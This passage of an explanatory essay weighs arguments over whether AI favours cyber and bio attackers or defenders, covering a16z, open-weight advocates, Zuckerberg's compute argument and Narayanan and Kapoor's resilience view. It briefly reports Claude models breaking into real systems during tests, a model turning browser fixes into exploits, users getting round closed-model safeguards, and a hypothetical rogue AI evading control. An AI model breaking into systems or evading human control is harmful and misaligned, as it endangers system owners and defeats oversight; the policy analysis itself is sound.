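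Andreessen had complained in his essay that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, so Thompson asked him for his own. Andreessen pointed out that existing systems were not seizing control of their computers. He said he would change his mind if an AI started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as hiring a hitman to kill him. The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 partly met this condition, but they were pursuing a task people had set, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

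Andreessen's firm, a16z, has since become more cautious than its founder was. In 2023 Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, suggests that a federal office test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as "the ability to evade human control". Sam Jones, whose startup Method Security builds AI systems for cyber offense and defense, said on the firm's podcast that AI is inherently not trustworthy as a raw material. Jones was talking about unpredictable errors, which can compound when a system makes many decisions across a company, and said that engineers have to build guardrails around the model before a security team can rely on it.

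### Who does the defending, and who pays

The essay ends with a five-part plan. Big companies should build AI as fast as they can, startups should do the same, and open-source AI should spread without any regulatory barriers. Governments should work with the private sector to "maximize society's defensive capabilities" in each area of risk. Finally, the West should beat China in AI. The first three parts only require governments not to interfere, but the fourth needs somebody to organize it, and Andreessen names no agency, budget or deadline. He also doesn't tie the speed of the first three to progress on the fourth, so his plan would allow the dangerous capabilities to arrive years before the defenses.

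Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, wrote beside its earlier call for defensive efforts that it all sounded great, "but … who will do it?" Jacobs noted that cyberdefense and biological defense are usually the business of governments, which Andreessen wanted to keep away from AI, and suspected him of welcoming the state as a customer but not as a regulator. The plan roughly fits that description. The position is consistent, since a government can buy defenses without restricting developers, but it works only if those defenses are enough without restrictions.

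There is a general reason to doubt that. Suppose a water company could spend $1 million on security to prevent an expected $5 million of harm, $4.5 million of it to the town and $500,000 to the company. The town would be far better off, but the company would be $500,000 worse off. Economists expect too little spending on this kind of protection because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen argues that AI will reach everyone because its sellers are greedy and want the largest possible market. Their greed may well spread AI to both attackers and defenders, but the water company would still lose money by buying the protection.

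On the firm's podcast, Neuberger said that cost was "at the root of the policy failures" in American cybersecurity, and that a bill in Congress had failed partly over who would pay. Chief executives had told her that they faced foreign governments, so their own government should pay. She also described the attack on Change Healthcare, which handled a third of American medical transactions. The attackers got in because the company had not required a second proof of identity at login, a cheap and familiar protection that doesn't need AI.

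Jones went further, noting that a water treatment plant may depend on a single IT employee. He said such organizations will not manage effective security "even with AI", and that the government probably needs to make them deploy government-managed technology. Jones calls himself an optimist about defense, yet he sees a much larger role for the state than Andreessen, who hoped it would mostly stay out of the way.

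Neuberger is optimistic because she expects AI to make defense cheaper. She argued that defense is harder than attack and still relies far more on manual work, so it has more to gain from automation. For example, AI agents could continuously attack a power company's network and report the vulnerabilities to the company, a service that used to cost too much to run at scale. If the cost of averting that $5 million of harm fell from $1 million to $300,000, the water company would have its own reason to pay. This is the best answer anyone at the firm has given to the funding problem, but somebody still has to fix the vulnerabilities. Neuberger herself said the improvement depends on defenders getting "our act together quickly".

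### What the firm has asked for since

Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto was harsher in tone. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes the manifesto's list of enemy ideas, which includes existential risk, trust and safety, and risk management. A government would probably need risk management to build biological defenses.

The 2025 roadmap is more practical. It asks Congress to let AI companies share information about cybercriminals without fear of antitrust law, to loosen the rules that slow banks' adoption of defensive AI, and to have the government "procure and deploy state-of-the-art defensive AI solutions". These are real steps toward the program that Andreessen left vague, although the roadmap still doesn't say how much the government should spend. Some of the money could go to companies that a16z has invested in, as Jacobs had predicted,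 but this doesn't make the purchases a bad idea.

The roadmap also claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk", because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That does not follow, even from the roadmap's own account, since it warns in the same passage that AI lets people with minimal technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. If more people can attack the water plant and its one IT employee has not installed any new defenses, the risk has gone up, even if good defensive products are available.

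In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault returned to the legal half of the 2023 argument, writing that bad actors will inevitably misuse open-source AI and that the authorities should punish them rather than blame the tools. Neuberger announced in *Technology is Security, for America and Her Allies* that she had joined the firm as a general partner.

Andreessen now says that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, not technological. The summary of his June 2026 interview, Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)*, lists regulation, policy choices and infrastructure among these barriers. Evidence from banking partly supports him. Ramaswamy said on the podcast that banks use AI much more against fraud than against money laundering, largely because the money-laundering rules can delay a new system for months. Pipeline security is evidence against his view of regulation. Washington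 imposed its first minimum security requirements on pipelines only after a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline for almost a week in 2021. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the president asked Neuberger how likely Russia was to launch cyberattacks on the United States. Neuberger recalled that the government had no answer because it had "zero visibility" into the minimum level of security in every other sector.

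## Open-source advocates and Meta's 2024 letter: more defenders, with more computing power

People who want developers to publish the weights of their AI models have two reasons for expecting good AI to win. Open-source advocates were already arguing in 2023 that if everybody can use and study capable models, far more people will use them for defense than for attack, and somebody will notice each flaw sooner. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg added the argument that if everybody has roughly the same models, the side with more computing power can get more out of them. Advocates expect that side to be governments and established companies.

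### More people who protect than attack

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, based his argument on the number of defenders in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The essay grew out of a critique of a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licenses for their developers. Howard objected that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A government that insisted on a guarantee would have to withhold the weights from the public and allow access to models only through restricted services like ChatGPT.

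Howard asked readers to imagine the opposite policy, in which the most powerful models are open to everyone. He expected some people to use them to hurt or rob others, but wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys" and would use the models "to create, and to protect". He thought that letting the world's leading academics in cybersecurity, bioweapons and manipulation all have full access to AI and share their findings would make people safer than limiting that access to a handful of people at one company.

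The number of well-meaning people proves little by itself, because most of them will use AI for tasks like writing letters and planning holidays, not for defense. In a town with 100,000 honest residents, five hackers and one IT employee at the water plant, five attackers face one defender. Howard's point about experts is better, since one researcher who finds a flaw can protect everybody who installs the fix. But it supports giving the weights to experts, which is a narrower policy than publishing them. Bengio suggested something like this in 2024. Trustworthy researchers would get controlled access to a model's code, and technical measures would stop them from taking a copy.

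An advocate can reply that someone would have to decide who is trustworthy, and that useful discoveries often come from people no committee would have picked. Open-source software is good evidence for this. Howard pointed out that nearly every website runs on an open-source web server, and that many people at first thought such projects were crazy.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took a similar position in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. More than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They also said they disagreed among themselves about how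 developers should manage and release open-source AI, so a person could sign without wanting every model published.

The signatories said that people had seen this "time and time again", presumably with software, but the evidence from software is weaker than they implied. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) looks at the research on whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more, and calls that debate inconclusive.

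Weights are also harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but a model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no one can read in this way, so outsiders mostly find its flaws by running it. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker who prefers the flawed one will keep using it. Bengio made this point about safeguards. He said that people can trick closed models too, but that attacks on an open model are much easier to find and its developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. Public scrutiny of an open model therefore helps honest users, who want the corrected version, more than it hinders attackers.

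### What a release adds

Advocates also answer critics by asking about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. They usually cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, includes it in his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) and summarizes it as showing that text-focused models had only very marginally increased the documented potential risks.

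The concept improved the debate by making critics name an alternative. Showing that an open model will help with a crime isn't enough if a closed model with weak safeguards would help too. A June 2026 essay by Florian Brand, included in Lambert's list, argues that people regularly get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this had caused many real harms before the feared harms from open models appeared. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a company that runs a closed model can block a workaround once it learns of it and can close the offender's account.

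A finding of low marginal risk also applies only to the models examined. The 2024 paper could only examine models that existed by then, so it is weak evidence about a model that can break into computers by itself. Bengio wrote that publishing the models of 2024 might well do more good than harm to safety, because academics could study them and they did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He disagreed with open-source advocates about what to do as the models improved.

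Howard thought there was time to find out. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI with general, human-level abilities by 2043 was below 1%, and warned against rushing into rules that would be hard to undo. At least one of the dangerous skills arrived well before 2043. By October 2026, a Chinese company was about to publish a model that could exploit most of the real software flaws in the company's own test.

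### Zuckerberg's letter

On July 23, 2024, Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, and Zuckerberg published a letter defending the decision to let anyone download them. According to TIME, he divided the possible harms into unintentional and intentional ones. Like the Mozilla signatories, he argued that scrutiny guards against unintentional harm, saying that open-source software had historically been more secure because more people could inspect it.

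Zuckerberg's answer on intentional harm was new. He wrote that as long as everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more compute (computing power) "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". Someone with more compute can run more copies of the same model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. A bank that runs 1,000 copies can examine 1,000 parts of its software at once, while a thief with one copy has to examine them one at a time.

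This gives a reason why defenders would stay ahead once everyone had the same model, which LeCun's version did not. It also makes the argument easier to test, because the argument holds only if the models are similar, the institutions with the compute are defenders, they use enough of it on defense, and the extra compute results in better protection.

Zuckerberg added that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because most tech companies' security is far below what is needed to stop Chinese spies from stealing the weights. He expected that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while startups, universities and small businesses would not. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Miotti's objection is right about criminals,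 most of whom could not steal a frontier model's weights. It is less convincing about China, because if Chinese spies already have the weights, publishing them mainly helps everyone else.

TIME also noted that Meta had business reasons for openness. Apple controls the iPhone and takes a cut of Meta's revenue there, and Zuckerberg did not want another company to have that kind of control over AI. He suggested that companies selling access to closed models have a financial reason to call open ones dangerous. Both suspicions are reasonable, so the two sides' motives don't give much reason to favor either argument.

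### How similar the models are

The part of Zuckerberg's argument about similar models has held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka measured how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. He used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, was 175.

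The best open model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability appears to be somewhat wider.

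With a lag of only a few months, a criminal with an open model and a bank with a closed one are using similar generations, as Zuckerberg wanted. The lag favors the bank, but it exists because some companies don't publish their best models. If they all did, defenders would lose that advantage and have only their compute. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the labs may be further ahead of open models than their customers are.

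Computing power does limit who can run these models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, many times what a home computer has. A criminal has to rent or steal time on large machines, and running hundreds of copies gets expensive. But the price is falling. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model, as of September, three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla presents this as good news, and for most users it is, but criminals can use the cheaper models too.

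### A race for 100 flaws

A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much protection a lead in compute might provide. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and a defender and an attacker search for them with the same model. The defender has 100 times the compute, and each search is random and independent of the other. For any given flaw, the defender finds it first with probability 100/101, or about 99%.

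But the defender has to win 100 such races. The chance of winning them all is 100/101 raised to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the attacker finds at least one flaw first nearly two times out of three. To have a 99% chance of finding all 100 first, the defender would need about 10,000 times the attacker's compute. If the program had 1,000 flaws, a defender with 100 times the attacker's compute would find them all first only about once in 21,000 tries.

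How reassuring this is depends on what one flaw lets an attacker do. On average, the attacker finds only one of the 100 flaws before the defender does, but could have used all 100 if no defender were searching. That is a large improvement for a shop, which suffers one break-in instead of 100, but a network that controls a dam may not be able to withstand even one. Miotti had the second kind of case in mind when telling TIME that, with catastrophic dangers, attackers need to get lucky once and defenders every time.

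The number of attackers also matters. If a defender has 100 times the compute of any one attacker but faces 50 of them, all searching the same program, it has only twice their combined compute. Its chance of finding a given flaw first drops to two in three, and its chance of finding all 100 flaws first is practically zero. Defenders can also combine their efforts, and they have more reason to share what they find. One patch from a software company protects millions of customers, while criminals often keep a useful flaw to themselves.

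The illustration is too pessimistic because it assumes that the two searches are independent. Two people who give the same model the same program will probably find many of the same flaws, and the easy ones first. In the extreme case, both sides find the flaws in the same order, and a defender who searches 100 times as fast finds every flaw first. Zuckerberg could therefore argue, though he doesn't seem to have done so, that if both sides use similar models, the defender can guess what the attacker will find. An attacker can undermine this advantage by training the model further on unusual material or searching in places that most people ignore.

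However, the illustration stops once somebody finds the flaw, and finding it first isn't enough. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the model GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, each needing only one click from the victim, at costs of around $1,000. The defenders had found those flaws first, but their fixes showed the attacker where to look. More compute for finding flaws does not help with this, though getting updates to users faster would.

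### When both sides search harder

AI also lets everyone search more. In 2019, before either side had tools like these, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. They found that for software flaws, growing investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model counts the flaws that the attacker knows and the defender doesn't. Let N be the number of flaws in the system, A the number the attacker's effort is enough to find, and D the number the defender's effort is enough to find. Neither side can find more than N. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

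min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Unlike the race above, this model ignores who got there first: a flaw that both sides find during the period does the attacker no good. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Known only to an attacker who searches equally hard | Known only to an attacker who searches a tenth as hard |
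|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to the halfway point, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. Beyond it, the defender has found so many that the attacker keeps finding ones the defender already knows about, and once the defender has found them all, the attacker has none left to use.

The last column shows the situation Zuckerberg described, in which defenders have more compute. A tenfold lead cuts the attacker's usable flaws by nine tenths at every level until both counts reach zero, so he is right that resources matter. But the number of usable flaws still rises from 0.9 to 2.5 before it falls. Zuckerberg looked only at who has more compute, so he missed that better AI for everyone could make software less safe for some years, even if defenders keep the same lead throughout.

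For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two searches are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. They found the same general pattern in more complex versions. Overlap between the two searches helps the defender, as in the race, and they thought automated tools might produce more overlap than people do. They concluded that the short-term effect of automation was unclear, but that automation would clearly favor defense in the long term if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones. That condition is hard to meet when companies also use AI to write large amounts of new code.

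The same pattern appears in their model of a land invasion. If an army can fortify only half its border, the invader will attack through a gap. Doubling the fortifications closes the gaps, so the second half is worth much more than the first. Their example of stopping too early is the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. The German army took advantage of the gap.

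High investment shifts the balance toward defense only if defenders can cover every point an attacker could use. This may be possible for a program with a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could do it with missiles, because the missiles would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall. In that case, they expected growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker. They left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work.

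### Why a vaccine is harder to make than a patch

Pathogens probably resemble the warship more than the program. Nobody can list every dangerous organism someone might engineer and prepare a vaccine for each, and an attacker needs only one. Bengio added that a rogue AI could choose whichever method most favors the attacker. He thought bioweapons were the prime candidate, because they can be developed secretly and released all at once. The defenders would be looking for a cure while the disease spread exponentially.

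The costs also differ. A software company writes a patch once and sends out copies for almost nothing, but every dose of a vaccine costs money. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million creating a virus, and vaccinating 8 billion people costs $10 per person. The defense would cost $80 billion, or 80,000 times as much as the attack, so a hundredfold lead in resources would be far from enough.

A lead in compute helps even less than a lead in money. Suppose getting a vaccine to most people takes a year, including two months to design it. With 100 times the compute, the designers might finish in less than a day, but testing, manufacturing and delivery would still take ten months. Miotti told TIME that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

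Howard had anticipated part of this problem. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers. He also expected AI to help find the equipment that needs protection, reasoning that an AI must be able to identify a weak point to exploit it. The plan is sensible and doesn't require defenders to have more computing power than attackers. But it does require somebody to secure the printers before the models that could misuse them are public, and neither Howard in his essay nor Zuckerberg in his argument about compute makes that a condition of publication.

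### Whose computing power

Zuckerberg also assumed that the institutions with the most compute would be the defenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. If Zuckerberg is right that the side with more compute can check the side with less, such a state could check its dissidents, who would have less compute.

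Chaudhry's example is somewhat dated, because China no longer needs Llama. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. Chaudhry's more general objection still holds, because compute gives an advantage to whoever owns it, whatever their aims.

Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation threaten poorer countries much more. The race for 100 flaws shows why, since a ministry with a tenth of its attacker's computing power finds a given flaw first only one time in 11. Richer defenders give it some protection, because a patch for a common program works in every country, but nobody abroad is likely to search for flaws in software the ministry wrote for itself.

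Advocates can answer that closed models would leave such a country worse off. Mozilla's 2026 report describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. In the report's introduction, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that people like them own their AI and could not have rented it. A country that depends on a foreign company for its cyberdefense can also lose that defense if the company or the company's government decides to cut off access. Open weights remove that danger, although the country still needs computers to run them.

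Howard worried most that only a few companies would be able to use the best models freely. Their employees would have the full model, while everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them, would see it through "a small window". If AI became very powerful, those companies could become more powerful than any state. Everyone who wanted power would then try to get a full model by stealing it, bribing someone, taking a job at the right company or training their own, which he estimated would cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Howard concluded that restrictions would leave the best AI with the rich and the unscrupulous, and that the rest of society would have nothing comparable to protect itself with.

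This is the best reason to be wary of restricting access, and it applies to governments as much as to companies. But it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument. Howard thought large differences in power lead to violence and oppression, while Zuckerberg counted on a large difference in compute to keep bad actors under control. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to explain why it is dangerous for a few institutions to have much better models but safe for them to have 100 times the compute.

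Publishing the weights doesn't remove the concentration of power either. Bengio pointed out that training costs were growing exponentially, so very few organizations would be able to train the most advanced systems, and those few would have immense power. They can also stop publishing weights, and a defender who relies on the next Llama has no say in that decision. About a year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta might have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

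Bengio thought democratic governments, not company executives, should decide which models are too dangerous to publish. He asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggested that anyone who wouldn't should think twice about publishing the weights of a system with human-level abilities. To limit the companies' power, he would make them share control with outside representatives and accept public scrutiny. This would address part of Howard's worry without arming attackers, but it depends on governments being able to supervise companies that may understand the technology far better than they do, and Howard doubted that governments could.

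### Publishing a model without its hacking skills

Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available AI could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

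The cuts doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but they removed only a small part of the skill that the new training had added. A likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same knowledge as writing it well. In its announcement of the model, Kimi reported that K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks in a demanding test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that wants a model this good at programming may not be able to keep it from being good at hacking too.

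Anyone with enough hardware can also try to restore what Moonshot removed. Howard wrote in 2023 that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, even if both were trained identically, because anyone can train the open one further on new data. The removal also affects defenders, since a hospital that uses the open model to test its own network gets the weaker version, while an attacker patient enough to retrain the model may recover what was removed.

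Moonshot could defend the release by arguing that its marginal risk is small. Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the tasks in the same test, so attackers could already download a model slightly better at hacking. The comparison is legitimate, but every developer can make it. If each new model is allowed to be slightly better at hacking than the last, scores can rise from 33% to 81% and beyond without any single release adding much.

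## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: defenses outside the model, and time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think society should put most of its protection against misuse outside the model, in the places where attacks land, such as mail filters, browsers, software updates and checks on DNA orders. Moonshot, by contrast, tried to make a release safer by changing what the model knew. Kapoor was also a lead author of the 2024 paper on marginal risk that open-source advocates cite.

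The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, that this won't require drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that AI will change the economy over decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledged in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the size of the response surprised them, and they began expanding the essay into a book.

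In Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument, companies, hospitals and regulators should strengthen protections that mostly exist already, sometimes with AI's help. LeCun instead wanted smarter AI to take down the bad AI, and Zuckerberg wanted institutions with more computing power to check people with less. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, defenders don't need to own the best model, but a great many organizations have to do their part.

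### Why a model can't recognize phishing

Narayanan and Kapoor explain their view of misuse with the example of an attack on a large company's staff. The attacker uses AI to scan social media for personal details, pick out people who have posted a lot about themselves, write each of them a tailored message, and exploit the accounts of anyone who gives up a password. A recruiter might ask an AI for most of the same things. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks, and only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or phishing.

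They conclude that refusals will always be a weak barrier, because a model strict enough to stop the criminal would also turn away the recruiter. They had already made this point in a March 2024 essay, which AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* sums up with a comparison to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's messages and browsing history. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. Attackers could also steal the extra data.

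The argument fits phishing better than it fits some other crimes. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, so refusing that request blocks little legitimate use. A company that runs its own model can also look for patterns across requests. If one account orders 5,000 personalized messages to the employees of one bank, the company can investigate, even if each message looks harmless. But the attacker can divide the work among several providers or run an open-weight model at home. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 paper on this problem, *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models*, by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. They grant that refusals put off casual attackers, but they object to treating refusals as the main defense.

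Narayanan and Kapoor prefer downstream defenses, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email. These include mail filters, staff training, browsers that warn about malicious websites, and operating systems that block unauthorized access. All of them developed over decades in response to human attackers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the stage where someone has to buy materials or order DNA.

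### Bug-finding tools as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI usually helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Their example in 2025 was fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it fail. Google had added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software and was finding potential flaws more effectively. If developers trained their models to refuse all bug hunting, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own.

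They took the comparison further in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, fuzzers, and related tools that work out which inputs lead a program down each possible path, have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because the people defending software paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems being tested. Society adapted to that jump in ability without restricting the tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether the further jump from language models calls for restrictions.

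They acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. For a brief period after the internet arrived, they write, the balance was "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset it again.

The precedent of fuzzers is encouraging, but a fuzzer typically only reports a crash. Someone with uncommon skills then has to work out whether the flaw behind it can be exploited, and write the attack. That kept many criminals from profiting from free fuzzers. Current models can do that expert work. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Free models therefore help unskilled attackers more than free fuzzers did, though they can also help defenders write patches.

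### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy they call resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. They reject nonproliferation, which uses measures such as licenses for developers or a ban on open weights to limit who can get powerful AI. Their objection is partly practical. Many organizations publish how they build their models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to keep capable AI scarce would have to watch more people every year.

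They also think having only a few models creates its own dangers. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, just as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. And a country that has relied on keeping a model secret has few other defenses if somebody steals it.

Andreessen and Howard opposed restriction for similar reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor say more about what happens if their own view is wrong. They sort resilience measures by how well they would work in different futures. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to adopt defensive AI would help in any future. Open models and wide access to AI for defense would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these two cautiously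 and being ready to change course.

The May 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Thompson accepted their view of the labor market but not their view of the risks. Thompson argued that AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this might justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling some models.

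Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a government needs an especially good reason to act before any harm has occurred, to burden people who didn't cause it, or to bypass normal lawmaking. They gave the example of the United States, which once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

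Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every limit. They consider controls on chip exports a modest measure, and they think evaluating models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But they doubt that restricting access to dangerous capabilities can give defenders more than a few months, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. Measurements by Raschka and Epoch AI support them on the length of that lag.

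Suppose 1,000 hospitals need a new AI security tool, and 20 of them install it each month. Attackers get an equally good tool after four months, when an open-weight model catches up. By then 80 hospitals have protection, and the last of the other 920 gets it almost four years later. Together, the hospitals spend about 21,000 months exposed. A restriction that doubled the defenders' head start to eight months would reduce this total by about 17%, while doubling the number of hospitals that install the tool each month would reduce it by about 58%.

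On these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor have their priorities right. But the example also suggests why restriction appeals to governments, since one decision can delay a release, while the faster rollout needs hundreds of hospitals to find money and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs lawmakers to provide funding, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get information quickly to the organizations that need it, and that the American federal government is not known for doing any of these well. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a powerful bug-finding model, important but insufficient. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices still lack the capacity to defend themselves. Their plan therefore needs the institutions they criticize to become much better at ordinary policymaking.

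### Who gets time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* is best known for its claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of a new AI method, the development of products that use it, and adoption, when people change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

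They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what the doctor already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulation slows adoption further.

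Slow adoption gives society time to adapt. Regulators can react to early accidents, as they did when they introduced automatic halts on trading after the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. An AI system also has to prove itself on small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they would let it run a factory.

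This protects people from AI that organizations adopt too early, but it does little against criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor said so in the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, after many readers had found their framework useful on jobs but unconvincing on safety. They pointed out that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They base their argument about misuse instead on the offense-defense balance and on society's ability to build resilience.

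Slow diffusion can make misuse worse, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't put it this way. Most defenders are organizations, while a criminal can download a model in an evening. A hospital that takes years to approve a new diagnostic tool, because a bad sepsis predictor could harm patients, may also take years to approve a new security tool, and its network keeps its old defenses in the meantime.

Rushed patches can cause failures of their own. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026, including one at the Federal Aviation Administration that halted every flight in the United States and a software bug that kept customers of several banks from withdrawing money. Thompson blames the wider trouble on several causes, including a growing number of AI attackers, years of neglected technology, and companies rushing out fixes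 that break other things. If that is right, defenders can't fully solve the problem by patching faster, because the testing that slows a patch down also keeps it from causing an outage.

### Threats with no checkpoint

Defense outside the model works best when every attack has to pass through a point where a defender can inspect it. Phishing emails, for example, pass through a mail server. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment, and needs the practical know-how that scientists pick up in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the defenses by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

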